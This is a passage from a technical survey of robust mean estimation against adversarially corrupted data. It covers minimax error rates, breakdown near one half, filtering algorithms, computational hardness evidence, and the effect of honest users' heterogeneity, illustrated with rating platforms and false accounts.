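The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off in block size. If the honest data are skewed, the median of an average of m points differs from the true mean by order σ/m, so this error shrinks as the blocks get larger. But false points can spoil a share of up to εm of the blocks. This moves the median of the block averages by about εm times their standard deviation σ/√m, or εσ√m, which grows with block size. The sum of the two errors is smallest when m is of order ε^(−2/3), and both are then of order σε^(2/3). If the honest data are symmetric, the skewness error disappears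 and the statistician can use small blocks. With one point per block, the method is the ordinary median. De Juan and Mazuelas showed that the median of block averages attains an error of order ε for a class of symmetric distributions that includes Gaussians and some distributions with heavy tails.

The trimmed mean attains the best rate for sub-Gaussian data, but on Gaussian data its error is still of order ε√log(1/ε), while the median's is of order ε. The median is therefore safer if the statistician is willing to assume that honest data are symmetric, and the trimmed mean is safer if they may be skewed.

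## Sample size, dimension and the limit at one half

The limits so far apply mainly to single numbers, very large samples and small contamination fractions. A platform with N users and d questions also needs to know how N, d and ε combine. For Gaussian data, Peng and Neykov settled this up to constant factors for every ε below one half. Honest points have an unknown mean, which may lie anywhere, and standard deviation σ in every direction. An adaptive replacement adversary changes k = εN of them. The squared minimax error is then of the order of the larger of two terms:

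- the sampling term, σ²d / (N(1 − 2ε))
- the contamination term, σ²ε² · log(e/(1 − 2ε))

Here e is about 2.718, the base of the natural logarithm. (The paper itself writes n for the dimension and d for the diameter of the set of possible means.)

When ε is small, 1 − 2ε and the logarithm are both close to 1, so the formula reduces to the simpler one given earlier, the larger of σ²d/N and σ²ε². Prasadan and Neykov (2024), in *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints*, had already proved this simpler version for ε up to any fixed level below one half. The constants in their proof depend on how close that level is to one half, so their result does not show how the error grows as ε approaches one half. When the mean may lie anywhere, the estimators in both papers use the values of σ and ε.

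### What N points are worth when k are false

The sampling term contains N(1 − 2ε), which equals N − 2k, where k is the number of false points. The term is the squared error expected from N − 2k clean points. If 10 of 1,000 points are false, the sample is equivalent to about 980 clean ones. If 400 are false, it is equivalent to about 200, and if 490 are false, about 20. Each false point reduces the effective sample size by two, because the adversary removes an honest point and uses the false one to cancel another.

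Peng and Neykov prove this by describing an adversary who does the cancelling. Suppose the true mean is drawn at random from a finite list that both sides know.

1. The adversary leaves N − 2k points alone and uses them, as a statistician would, to work out how probable each mean on the list is.
2. The adversary draws a decoy mean from the list with those probabilities.
3. The adversary arranges the other 2k points in k pairs. In each pair, a coin toss selects one point, and the adversary replaces it with a draw from the Gaussian centred on the decoy.

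Every pair now contains one point from the true distribution and one from the decoy's, in random order, so the pairs do not help distinguish the true mean from the decoy. Neither do the untouched points, because given those points the two means have the same probability distribution. Swapping the two would therefore not change the distribution of anything the statistician sees, so the estimate is, on average, as far from the true mean as from the decoy.

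For any estimate, the average of its squared distances to two points is at least a quarter of the squared distance between them. The true mean and the decoy are independent draws from the same distribution, so the squared distance between them is on average twice that distribution's variance. A quarter of that is half the variance, and the variance equals the squared error of the best estimator that has only the N − 2k untouched points. The squared error is therefore at least half of what that estimator would achieve.

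This is a two-point argument in which the adversary picks the second point after looking at the data. The adversary does not use the true mean. Peng and Neykov note that the swap does not require Gaussian data, so the same proof may work for other estimation problems.

### Why the contamination term does not contain d

The total variation distance between two Gaussians with the same σ in every direction depends only on the distance between their means. Two populations that differ on one question out of a million are therefore exactly as hard to tell apart as two that differ by the same amount when only one question is asked, so extra questions do not let the adversary hide a larger gap in the two-point argument.

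A cleverer attack cannot gain by spreading false data over many directions, because there is an estimator that attains the rate. Prasadan and Neykov construct one from pairwise comparisons much like those of Chen, Gao and Ren. Each comparison takes two candidate means and picks the one that is closer to a majority of the data points, which applies the idea of the median along the line between the candidates.

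Suppose one candidate lies within a distance r of the true mean and the other is several times r away. According to Peng and Neykov, when ε is between one quarter and one half, the probability that the wrong candidate wins is at most

exp(−c·N(1 − 2ε)·r²/σ²)

for some constant c. This holds only if r is at least a constant times σε√log(e/(1 − 2ε)). For smaller r, the honest majority may be too thin to outvote the false points, and collecting more votes does not help. Squaring this threshold gives the contamination term. It does not involve d because each vote takes place along a single line.

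The error depends on dimension through the number of candidates. The number needed to cover a ball in d dimensions grows exponentially in d, and a good candidate has to win the vote against every distant one. All these votes are likely to be correct only if N(1 − 2ε)r²/σ² is at least of order d. Solving for r² gives the sampling term, so d multiplies only the part of the error that more data can reduce.

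The full estimator starts with widely spaced candidates and repeats the votes on finer and finer grids. At each stage, it measures the distance from each candidate to the farthest candidate that beats it, and selects the candidate for which this distance is smallest. There are exponentially many candidates, so the estimator is useful in proofs but impractical to run.

### How much data is worth collecting

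When ε is small, the sampling error and the contamination error (the square roots of the two terms) are equal when N is about d/ε². In the earlier example, with 100 questions, σ = 1 and 2 percent false accounts, that was about 250,000 users. With 1 percent false accounts, it would be about one million. The table shows both errors for ε = 1 percent, ignoring constants, and adds a survey with a million questions.

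| Number of users N | Sampling error, d = 100 | Sampling error, d = 1,000,000 | Contamination error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With 100 questions and 10,000 users, the sampling error is ten times the contamination error, so removing every false account would barely improve the guarantee. Growing to a million users cuts the error to a tenth. Growing from one million to 100 million barely reduces it further, so the platform would do better to spend the money on finding false accounts. Because the formula leaves out constants, the point at which adding users stops helping much could be several times higher or lower than a million.

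With a million questions, the turning point moves to ten billion users, which is more than there are people, so sampling error dominates at any realistic sample size. The false accounts still contribute an error of about 0.01, measured across all the answers together. The adversary can spread this error evenly, which shifts each answer by 0.00001, or concentrate all of it on one answer.

The same calculation gives the number of false points a sample can contain before the error rises above its usual order. Setting ε = √(d/N) gives k = √(dN), which is about 10,000 for a million points in 100 dimensions. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians*, contrast this with the case where the statistician knows only a bound on the variance. The contamination error is then of order √ε, and the number of false points that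 leave the usual accuracy intact is only of order d, or about 100 in this example.

### Half of the data

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 ratings, of which 500 cluster around 6 and 500 around 60. If the adversary controls half of the data, either cluster could be the honest one, and no method can tell which. The same argument holds however far apart the clusters are, so the error has no upper limit.

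A replacement adversary can hide a total variation distance of up to 2ε between two distributions, and an additive adversary can hide up to ε/(1 − ε). Both limits reach 1 at ε = 1/2. Total variation distance is never more than 1, so either adversary can then make any population look like any other. Beyond one half, the best a statistician can do is return a list of answers, one of which is close to the truth.

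The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can make its error arbitrarily large. It is effectively zero for the sample mean and one half for the median. If the true mean may lie anywhere, no estimator can have a breakdown point above one half.

As the corrupted fraction ε approaches one half, how fast the error grows depends on the tails of the honest data. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024) analyse this in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* through the overlap of two distributions, which is the area under both probability curves and equals 1 minus their total variation distance. A replacement adversary can make two populations indistinguishable only if they overlap by at least 1 − 2ε. This minimum is 0.2 when ε is 0.4 and 0.002 when ε is 0.499.

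Because Gaussian curves fall off quickly, the gap between the means of two Gaussians grows slowly as their overlap shrinks. The overlap is 0.2 when the means are 2.6σ apart, 0.02 at 4.7σ and 0.002 at 6.2σ. The unavoidable error is half the gap, and it grows roughly like the square root of log(1/(1 − 2ε)).

Data with bounded variance can have a much wider gap. Write δ for 1 − 2ε, and let two populations share a group at 0 that makes up a share δ of each. The rest of one population lies at a and the rest of the other at −a. Each has variance δ(1 − δ)a², so a can be as large as σ/√(δ(1 − δ)). The means are (1 − δ)a and −(1 − δ)a, and half the gap between them is

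(1 − δ)a = σ√((1 − δ)/δ) = σ√(2ε/(1 − 2ε)).

No pair of populations with the same overlap has means farther apart. The shared group makes up a fraction δ of each population, so its average can lie at most σ√((1 − δ)/δ) from that population's mean. Chen and colleagues proved that, with enough data, an estimator can attain an error of order σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) in any dimension.

The table gives the limits in units of σ for a replacement adversary. The exact Gaussian figures are for the median of a very large one-dimensional sample, and the column beside them gives the square root of the contamination term.

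| ε | Clean points that 1,000 points are worth | Gaussian, exact | Gaussian, from the formula | Bounded variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 1.28 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| 0.49 | 20 | 2.33 | 1.09 | 7.0 |
| 0.499 | 2 | 3.09 | 1.34 | 22 |

As ε rises from 0.4 to 0.499, the exact Gaussian limit grows by a factor of 2.4 and the bounded-variance limit by a factor of 11. If honest ratings follow a Gaussian with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, and 49.9 percent of all ratings are false, the adversary cannot push the median of a very large sample past about 9.1.

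When a survey has many questions, the loss of effective sample size can increase the error more than this. A survey with 100 questions and 10,000 users has an effective sample of 2,000 when ε is 0.4 and of 20 when ε is 0.499. Its sampling error rises tenfold, from about 0.22 to 2.2, and becomes larger than the contamination error. Peng and Neykov leave open how the error behaves near one half when the statistician does not know σ, when the variance differs between directions, or when honest data have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

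A high breakdown point does not make an estimator accurate. Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, point out that two simple methods, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, have breakdown point one half but are far from the best error in high dimensions. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Tukey's median is the point that maximises the smallest share of the data on one side of any plane through it. It does attain the best rate, but its breakdown point is only one third.

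A statistician who knows ε can also artificially raise the breakdown point to one half by using an accurate method when ε is small and the geometric median when it is large. The combined method is no more accurate than the geometric median at high contamination, so Dalalyan and Minasyan prefer to judge an estimator by the largest ε at which it keeps the best rate. Their own method, which repeatedly reweights the data, keeps that rate to within a logarithmic factor for ε up to about 0.28.

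### When dimension matters

Peng and Neykov's formula assumes the same variance in every direction. In real data some directions vary much more than others, and then the total variance and the largest directional variance play separate roles. Write T for the total variance and L for the largest directional variance. Dalalyan and Minasyan show that, for Gaussian data, no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of

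√(T/N) + ε√L.

Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy built an estimator that attains this for any covariance matrix, any sample size and every ε below some fixed constant. To guarantee the bound with probability 1 − p, they add a term √(L·log(1/p)/N), which does not depend on the dimension either. The unavoidable error is therefore of order ε√L in any dimension.

Even the sampling error depends on d only through T. The two errors are equal when N is about (T/L)/ε², where T/L, called the effective rank, is between 1 and d. For 100 independent coordinates with variance 1, the effective rank is 100, so the errors are equal at about a million users, as in the example above. For 100 copies of one variable with variance 1, the effective rank is 1, so the errors are equal at about 10,000 users. Both errors are then about 0.1 instead of 0.01, because L is 100.

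A factor of √d enters the unavoidable error if the statistician has a bound only on the total variance. Suppose a platform knows only that T is at most 100 for its 100 questions. The answers could be independent, with L = 1, or they could all be copies of one opinion, with L = 100, and a guarantee has to cover both cases. With 1 percent false accounts, the unavoidable error is of order 0.01 if the answers are independent and 0.1 if they are copies, because the adversary can then shift all 100 answers together. Checking that each question has variance 1 does not rule out the worse case, since identical answers can each have variance 1. With a million questions and a total variance of a million, the two errors are of order 0.01 and 10. Conclusions about large models therefore depend heavily on which variance is assumed to be bounded.

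A poor estimator can also add a factor of √d to the error, even when L is small. Suppose the 100 answers are independent, 1 percent of accounts are false, and every false account gives an enormous answer to every question. Each coordinate's median then moves by 0.0127, and the coordinate-wise median moves by 0.0127 · √100, or 0.127. With a million questions it would move by 12.7.

Removing distant points and averaging the rest is no better, because false points can all lie in one direction at an ordinary distance from the mean, as in Bahng and Zhang's example. Dalalyan and Minasyan note that such points move the average by about ε√d even if the statistician knows exactly which points lie too far from the true mean.

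The coordinate-wise median fails because it uses medians along only d directions. In the example, the median of the data along the diagonal, where all 100 answers rise together, moves by only 0.0127, while the coordinate-wise estimate moves ten times as far. This mismatch is evidence against the estimate. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy's estimator uses such evidence by taking the median of the data along every direction and returning the point whose projections are as close as possible to all these medians.

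In a large sample, the true mean agrees with each directional median to within order ε√L. The estimate fits the medians at least as well as the true mean does, so it differs from the true mean by at most twice that amount in every direction. This includes the direction from the true mean to the estimate, so the whole error is of order ε√L. To keep d out of the sampling error as well, Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy first smooth each median by averaging it over random perturbations of the data. Their method takes time exponential in d.

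### How far an adversary can move an estimate

In the survey with 100 questions and 10,000 users, sampling error hides the damage done by false accounts, but those accounts still change the result. *Empirical sensitivity*, which Iverson and colleagues introduced, measures that change. It compares the estimate from the corrupted data with the estimate the same method would have produced from the clean sample, not with the true value. It is defined as the root mean square, over random clean samples, of the farthest an adversary can move the estimate by changing at most εN points.

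Their main theorem concerns estimators that are accurate on clean Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction. If the expected squared error on clean data is at most a constant times d/N, whatever the true mean, then for some true mean the empirical sensitivity is at least of order

ε + √(εd/N).

This holds in every dimension and for every ε that allows at least one false point. N must exceed a threshold that depends on the constant in the accuracy condition but not on d.

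With 100 questions, 10,000 users and 1 percent false accounts, both terms are 0.01, so the adversary can move the estimate by an amount on the order of 0.01. The estimate's ordinary sampling error is about 0.1, so someone comparing it with the true mean would hardly notice the shift. The shift could still matter to a seller whose product scores almost the same as a rival's.

The √(εd/N) term exceeds ε when N is below d/ε. With a million questions and a million users it is 0.1, ten times ε. It arises even if the adversary only replaces a random εN points with fresh honest ones. An estimator with the best possible accuracy on clean data must have variance of order d/N for some true mean. Suppose the sample is divided into about 1/ε blocks of εN points each. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance of the estimate is at most half the sum of the average squared changes caused by redrawing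 each block separately. So redrawing a typical block must change the estimate by a squared amount of order ε · d/N. Redrawing honest points changes the ordinary sample mean by no more than this order.

The ε term requires an adversary who falsifies data. When the number of false points is at most of order √N, the adversary in the proof picks points at random and shifts them all by a fixed amount s, without looking at the data. The resulting sample is nearly indistinguishable from one drawn from a population whose true mean has moved by εs. An accurate estimate has to move when the true mean does, so it also moves when the adversary shifts the points. For larger numbers of false points, the proof uses a coupling between two Gaussians whose means differ by ε. That adversary looks at the data but decides about each point separately.

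Iverson and colleagues also show that some estimator comes within logarithmic factors of this lower bound whenever ε is below one third. On clean data, it returns exactly the sample mean with high probability. When some points are false, it stays close to the sample mean of the original honest data, so it keeps that sample's sampling error. The method is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can be as stable.

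## What efficient algorithms can reach

The estimators that attain the best error in high dimensions have so far been too slow to run. An algorithm is called efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of points N, the dimension d and 1/ε. The two-point argument limits every method, however slow. Efficient methods may face a stricter limit, but the evidence for it either rests on unproved hypotheses or covers only some algorithms, so a new algorithm could still beat that limit.

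### Medians in many dimensions

The coordinate-wise median is fast, but small errors in its d coordinates combine into a total error of order ε√d. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median can do as badly if all the false points lie in the same direction.

The Tukey median avoids the factor √d because it takes every direction into account, but there are infinitely many directions to check. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a similar estimator that checks only a finite grid of them, but the grid grows exponentially with d. If 100 questions required 2¹⁰⁰ directions, a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

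Trying random directions rarely helps to find the false points. Suppose they lie 10 away from the mean along some direction u. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between u and a random direction is typically about 0.1, so along the random direction the false points are only about 1 away from the mean, which is the ordinary scatter of honest points.

Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm for it would also efficiently solve a large class of problems for which no efficient algorithm has been found in decades. But as Hopkins and Li (2019) note in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, this result is about worst-case datasets. It also doesn't rule out another estimator that is both fast and equally accurate.

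### Filtering

In 2016, two research groups independently found efficient estimators whose error hardly depends on the dimension. The most practical method from this work is filtering, which uses the variance to find suspicious directions.

Suppose false points make up a share ε of the data and shift the sample mean by an amount s along some direction. On average, they must then lie s/ε from the true mean in that direction. Their average squared distance is at least (s/ε)², so they add about

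ε · (s/ε)² = s²/ε

to the variance. If 1 percent of the points shift the mean by 0.1, they lie 10 away on average and add about 1 to the variance, which doubles it if honest data have variance 1. An adversary therefore cannot shift the mean far without inflating the variance in some direction. Standard software quickly finds the direction of largest variance, which is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

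Filtering repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction v along which their variance is largest.
3. If that variance is close to what honest data could produce, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, remove points that are extreme along v and go back to step 1.

Suppose a survey has a million users and 100 questions, and 10,000 of the points are false and all lie 10 away from the true mean in the same direction. The variance in that direction is about 1.98. If all the points were honest, the largest variance in any direction would be about 1.02, so the attack is easy to detect. Almost no honest points lie more than 5 from the mean in that direction, so one round of filtering separates the false points from the honest ones almost perfectly.

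Step 4 is harder when false points lie closer to the center of the data. For Gaussian data, the algorithm looks for a distance beyond which there are far more points than expected from a Gaussian, and removes the points beyond it. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the variance is clearly too large, some cut of this kind removes a set in which fewer than a third of the points are honest.

If the statistician knows only a bound on the variance, honest data may also have distant points, so the algorithm removes points at random. It gives each of the εN most extreme points a score equal to its squared distance from the sample mean along v, then removes each of them with probability proportional to its score, always removing the most extreme one. When the variance is too large, false points hold at least half of the total score, so on average each round removes at least as many false points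 as honest ones. Since there are only εN false points, the algorithm probably loses no more than a small multiple of εN honest points before it stops. It could take up to N rounds, but Diakonikolas and Kane report that a handful usually suffice on real datasets.

Filtering does not need to find every false point. If the 10,000 false points in the example were each at distance 10 from the true mean, in random directions, they would mostly cancel out and shift the mean by only about 0.001.

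### The accuracy of filtering

The final error depends on how much extra variance the adversary can conceal. A replacement adversary can delete the most extreme share ε of honest points along v. For Gaussian data, this lowers the variance by order ε·log(1/ε), which makes room for false points that raise it by as much. Setting s²/ε equal to ε·log(1/ε) gives a shift of

s = ε√log(1/ε).

If the statistician knows only that the variance is at most σ², the honest data might barely vary along v, so false points could account for all of σ². Setting s²/ε equal to σ² gives s = σ√ε. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that efficient algorithms attain both rates in any dimension. These algorithms need about d/ε² points and the covariance matrix for the first rate, and about d/ε points, up to a logarithmic factor, for the second. According to *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (University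 of Washington, 2025), nobody knows whether an efficient method can do without the logarithmic factor.

The table compares these rates with the limits that apply to any method when 1 percent of the data are false. It sets σ = 1 and omits constants. The Gaussian and sub-Gaussian rows assume a known covariance matrix.

| Honest data | Limit for any method | Best general efficient rate | Limit at 1% | Efficient rate at 1% |
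|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, additive adversary | ε | ε | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian, replacement adversary | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Bounded fourth moments, covariance unknown | ε^(3/4) | √ε | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| Bounded variance | √ε | √ε | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Efficient methods match the limit in three of the five rows. The gaps in the other two differ in their causes and in the evidence that they are real.

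### The Gaussian gap and statistical queries

Filtering and most other known estimators use the data mainly through averages. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) proves a limit for algorithms that use only averages, called statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a bounded function, such as one that equals 1 if a user's third answer is above 7 and 0 otherwise. It then receives the function's average over the population to within some tolerance τ, with no access to individual points. Spectral methods, moment methods and many kinds of local search fit this description. Estimating an average to within τ from real data takes about 1/τ² points.

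In the proof, the honest data are Gaussian with variance 1, and their mean is a distance t from zero along an unknown direction v. The adversary changes the data along v so that their first q moments, which are the averages of x, x², ..., x^q, equal those of a Gaussian with mean zero. The data remain Gaussian with mean zero in all directions perpendicular to v.

An algorithm that measures only low moments therefore detects nothing unusual. It could measure moments of order q + 1, but it would need nearly all of the roughly d^(q+1) such moments in d dimensions. It could also test directions one by one, but the data look almost Gaussian along any direction nearly perpendicular to v. Since a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, the search takes too long.

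A statistical-query algorithm needs a running time of at least d raised to a power of order log(1/ε)^(1/4) to reach an error of order ε. This power grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no fixed polynomial in d is enough for every ε. The same paper gives an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε in time d raised to a power of order √log(1/ε). At 1 percent contamination, the two expressions are about 1.5 and 2.1, and unknown constants multiply both. The theorem therefore describes what happens as ε tends to zero, and it can't be used to calculate how much more running time better accuracy requires at 1 percent.

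The construction fails if the adversary can only add points. To bring the overall mean along v back to zero, the false points must average about −t/ε, so their average square is at least about t²/ε². The honest points, a share 1 − ε of the data, contribute at least 1 − ε to the overall average square, so the average square of the false points cannot exceed 1 if the total is to be 1. Therefore t is at most about ε, and an adversary who matches even two moments can shift the mean no further than the unavoidable amount. An adversary who can replace points avoids this limit by deleting extreme honest points.

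In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can reach an error of order ε against additive adversaries, including adaptive ones. Filtering one direction at a time is not enough to reach this error. With a million points, an adversary can place 10,000 false ones about 2.3 standard deviations from the mean, which shifts the sample mean by 0.023 standard deviations. About as many honest points lie beyond that distance on the same side, so a cut there would remove both.

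Their algorithm instead examines several perpendicular directions together, and the number of directions grows only logarithmically. An honest point may be extreme in one direction but is rarely extreme in many at once. Examining directions together therefore removes the influence of false points from all but a few dimensions, where checking every direction is feasible. For small ε, the error can come as close as desired to about 1.77ε, though getting closer takes longer. The lower limit for any method is about 1.25ε.

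### How far to trust this evidence

Some efficient algorithms are not statistical-query algorithms. The standard example is Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of linear equations. Another is lattice basis reduction, which can find a hidden direction if the data take almost exactly discrete values along that direction. Both rely on nearly exact structure, which poisoned Gaussian data need not have, so neither is an obvious way to beat the bound.

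A related kind of evidence rules out tests based on low-degree polynomials, but it is not always reliable. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) reports that it fails for a similar problem, where the task is to find a low-dimensional subspace that contains much of the data.

*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the case for the Gaussian gap. It studies tests that compare a polynomial of all the data with a threshold. Earlier low-degree bounds covered only polynomials whose average differs clearly between the two hypotheses, relative to their random variation. The new theorem covers any polynomial whose degree is below a small power of d. If the data along the hidden direction match q moments of a Gaussian, such a test needs at least about d^(q/4) points.

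Statistical-query bounds had suggested that about d^(q/2) points were needed. The paper also constructs a case in which a threshold test succeeds with about d^(q/4) points, although it takes somewhat more than polynomial time. Such tests therefore need less data than the older bounds suggested, but fast methods still need more than slow ones. To beat the filtering rate by a factor of B² on Gaussian data, a threshold test needs at least about d^(B/4) points, while a slow method needs only a number proportional to d. The extra data needed again becomes large only when ε is extremely small.

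### The gap for bounded fourth moments

A bound on fourth moments is difficult to use efficiently if the covariance is unknown.

Suppose honest data have variance at most 1 and fourth moment at most 3 in every direction, as a standard Gaussian does, and that their variance along some direction v is only 0.5. An adversary can then place 1 percent of the points about 7 from the mean along v. These points shift the mean by 0.07 but raise the variance only to about 1, so filtering by variance does not detect them. They also add 0.01 · 7⁴, or about 24, to the fourth moment along v. The attack is therefore easy to detect if v is known, but no known efficient method finds the direction of largest fourth moment for arbitrary data.

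If the statistician knows that the honest data have variance 0.5 along v, an observed variance of 1 is enough to reveal the attack. Diakonikolas and Kane show that efficient algorithms can achieve ε^(3/4) error when the covariance is known.

Statistical-query bounds cannot establish this gap because they count queries, not processing time. Hopkins and Li explain that a statistical-query algorithm can reach the best rate with a polynomial number of queries, but every known version takes exponential time to process the answers. They therefore relate the problem to a question about graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges).

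The expansion of a group of nodes in a graph is the probability that a random edge from a random node in the group leads outside it. The small-set expansion hypothesis is that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which every group of a certain small size has expansion near 1 from graphs in which some group of that size has expansion near 0. The hypothesis is unproved, but researchers widely use it to argue that other problems are hard.

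Hopkins and Li turn each node of the graph into a data point so that the points have the same variance in every direction. If a random step rarely leaves some group containing a share ε of the nodes, that group becomes a cluster about 1/√ε from the centre, where the most damaging false points lie when only the variance is bounded. If the graph has no such group, there is no such cluster, and the points' higher moments can be as well behaved as a Gaussian's. An efficient algorithm that could certify bounded fourth moments for arbitrary data would therefore refute the hypothesis.

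This rules out improving current methods that rely on such certificates, but another kind of algorithm might estimate the mean without them. A result by Hopkins and Li covers every efficient algorithm, but it assumes instead that the honest distribution is resilient, meaning that removing any share ε of it moves the mean only slightly. They show that an efficient method guaranteeing an error of smaller order than √ε for sufficiently resilient data would refute a stronger version of the hypothesis in which the poorly expanding group is unique.

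Uniqueness matters because it makes the points outside the cluster resilient. A good estimator would then have to return their mean, which differs from the mean of all the points by order √ε. Without a cluster, the estimate would be close to the mean of all the points, so comparing the two would reveal whether a cluster exists. Hopkins and Li describe the stronger hypothesis as plausible but nonstandard. Both results hold even if the adversary is oblivious and can only add points.

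Many common distributions avoid this difficulty because their moment bounds have sum-of-squares proofs, which are short algebraic proofs that a computer can find. Hopkins and Li give the examples of distributions with independent coordinates and strongly log-concave distributions, whose probability curves fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. For these, efficient algorithms reach an error of ε^(1−1/k) when the k-th moment is bounded, which is ε^(3/4) for the fourth moment.

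As of December 2025, the University of Washington notes list the general problem as open for fixed k ≥ 4. They also cite a 2025 result by Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel that makes the problem easy when k is very large, apparently at least a power of d. The gap therefore concerns honest data with a few bounded moments and no other known structure.

### When only a few coordinates matter

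Sometimes the statistician knows that most coordinates of the mean are zero. The mean is called s-sparse if at most s of its d coordinates are nonzero. With clean Gaussian data, averaging each coordinate and keeping the largest averages achieves a fixed accuracy with about s·log d points. Slow robust methods need about the same number, but the known efficient ones need about s²·log d. With a million coordinates and s = 100, these figures are roughly 1,400 and 140,000, ignoring constants.

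The required number of samples, N, grows as s² because efficient algorithms search for excess variance. If false points add a fixed amount of variance along a direction spread evenly over s coordinates, they change s² entries of the covariance matrix by order 1/s each. Random error in each entry is of order 1/√N, so the changes stand out only when N is larger than about s².

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed that here too, a statistical-query algorithm with substantially fewer than s² points needs more than polynomial time, even against an additive adversary. Poisoning therefore appears to create a computational difficulty that is absent with clean data. The University of Washington notes still describe this gap as a conjecture.

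Ma and colleagues avoid the larger sample size under extra assumptions. Their method first identifies the nonzero coordinates, then applies an ordinary robust estimator to only those. With bounded variance, it needs about s/ε points, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is nearly proportional to d. It also requires a bound on the third moment of each coordinate, and every nonzero coordinate of the mean must be at least of order σ√ε so that it can be detected individually. The result is compatible with the conjecture because this size requirement excludes some sparse means. For example, a mean of length 1 spread evenly over s coordinates has entries of 1/√s, which fall below the threshold when s is much larger than 1/ε.

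## When honest users disagree

When an adversary controls f whole accounts out of N, the contamination fraction is ε = f/N. The harm the adversary can do depends on how much honest users differ from one another.

### Sampling noise and heterogeneity

Suppose every honest user supplies m ratings. Averaging each user's ratings reduces the sampling noise to σ/√m but does not reduce heterogeneity, the differences that would remain between users' averages even if each user supplied unlimited ratings.

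If the personal averages have standard deviation ζ, the averages that the platform computes for its users have variance

ζ² + σ²/m.

A platform that knows only this variance cannot avoid an error of order √ε times the standard deviation. The table gives figures for σ = 2, ζ = 0.5 and 1 percent false users, ignoring constants.

| Ratings per user | Standard deviation of user averages | Unavoidable error |
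|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

At 16 ratings per user, sampling noise and heterogeneity contribute equally to the error. Beyond that, extra ratings help less and less, and the error never falls below 0.05.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction for text. Asked to complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time, some people write Roger Federer and others Rafael Nadal, and they would still disagree after a million sentences each. Sampling noise adds to this disagreement. When each record is a list of d numbers, the average of a user's m records typically lies about σ√(d/m) from their personal average. With a million numbers per record, σ = 1 and 100 records per user, that distance is 100, so the averages of users with identical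 tastes can be far apart.

### Users whose answers lie in a known range

Of 1,000 users, 990 answer −1 and 10 answer +1. The platform knows that 10 of the users are attackers, but not which ones. If the attackers are the ten who answered +1, the honest average is −1. But those ten could be an honest minority, with the attackers among the users who answered −1. The honest average would then be about −0.98, from 980 users who answered −1 and 10 who answered +1. Any single estimate of the honest average is off by at least about 0.01 in one of these cases. Asking every user the same question a thousand more times would not help, because each could repeat the same answer.

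El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove the general version. Each of N users supplies a vector in a ball of radius Δ, and f of them, at most half, are corrupt. For every estimator, there is a case in which its distance from the average of the honest vectors is at least

Δf/(N − f).

The proof is a two-point argument about users:

1. Choose a direction u of length 1. Let N − f users supply −Δu and the other f supply +Δu.
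2. If the f users who supplied +Δu are corrupt, the honest average is −Δu.
3. If f of the users who supplied −Δu are corrupt instead, the honest users are N − 2f at −Δu and f at +Δu. Their average is −Δu + (2f/(N − f))Δu.
4. The estimator receives the same N vectors either way, so it returns the same answer. The two averages are 2Δf/(N − f) apart, so the answer is at least half that distance from one of them.

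The published theorem puts an extra factor of ½ on the squared error, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that an adapted proof removes.

The ordinary mean comes within a factor of two of this limit. If the platform rejects every vector outside the ball, f false users can shift the average by at most 2Δf/N, or 0.02 in the example. Elaborate robust estimators therefore improve little on the mean when the only assumption is that answers lie in a known ball. They help more when that ball is much wider than the typical distance between honest users.

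More questions usually make the ball larger. If each of 100 answers lies between −1 and +1, the vectors lie in a ball of radius 10, and the limit rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1. The adversary reaches this limit by shifting all 100 answers together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this growth with dimension to argue that large models cannot be both accurate and secure.

### Bounded variance instead of a ball

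Suppose the platform knows only that the average squared distance of honest users from their own mean is at most ζ². Let N − f users supply 0 and f users supply a number a. If the f users are honest, they make up a share p = f/(N − f) of the honest users. The honest mean is then pa and the variance is at most pa², so a can be as large as ζ/√p. If the f users are corrupt, the honest mean is 0. The two means are ζ√p apart, and the squared error in one of the cases is at least

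ζ²p/4 = ζ²f / (4(N − f)),

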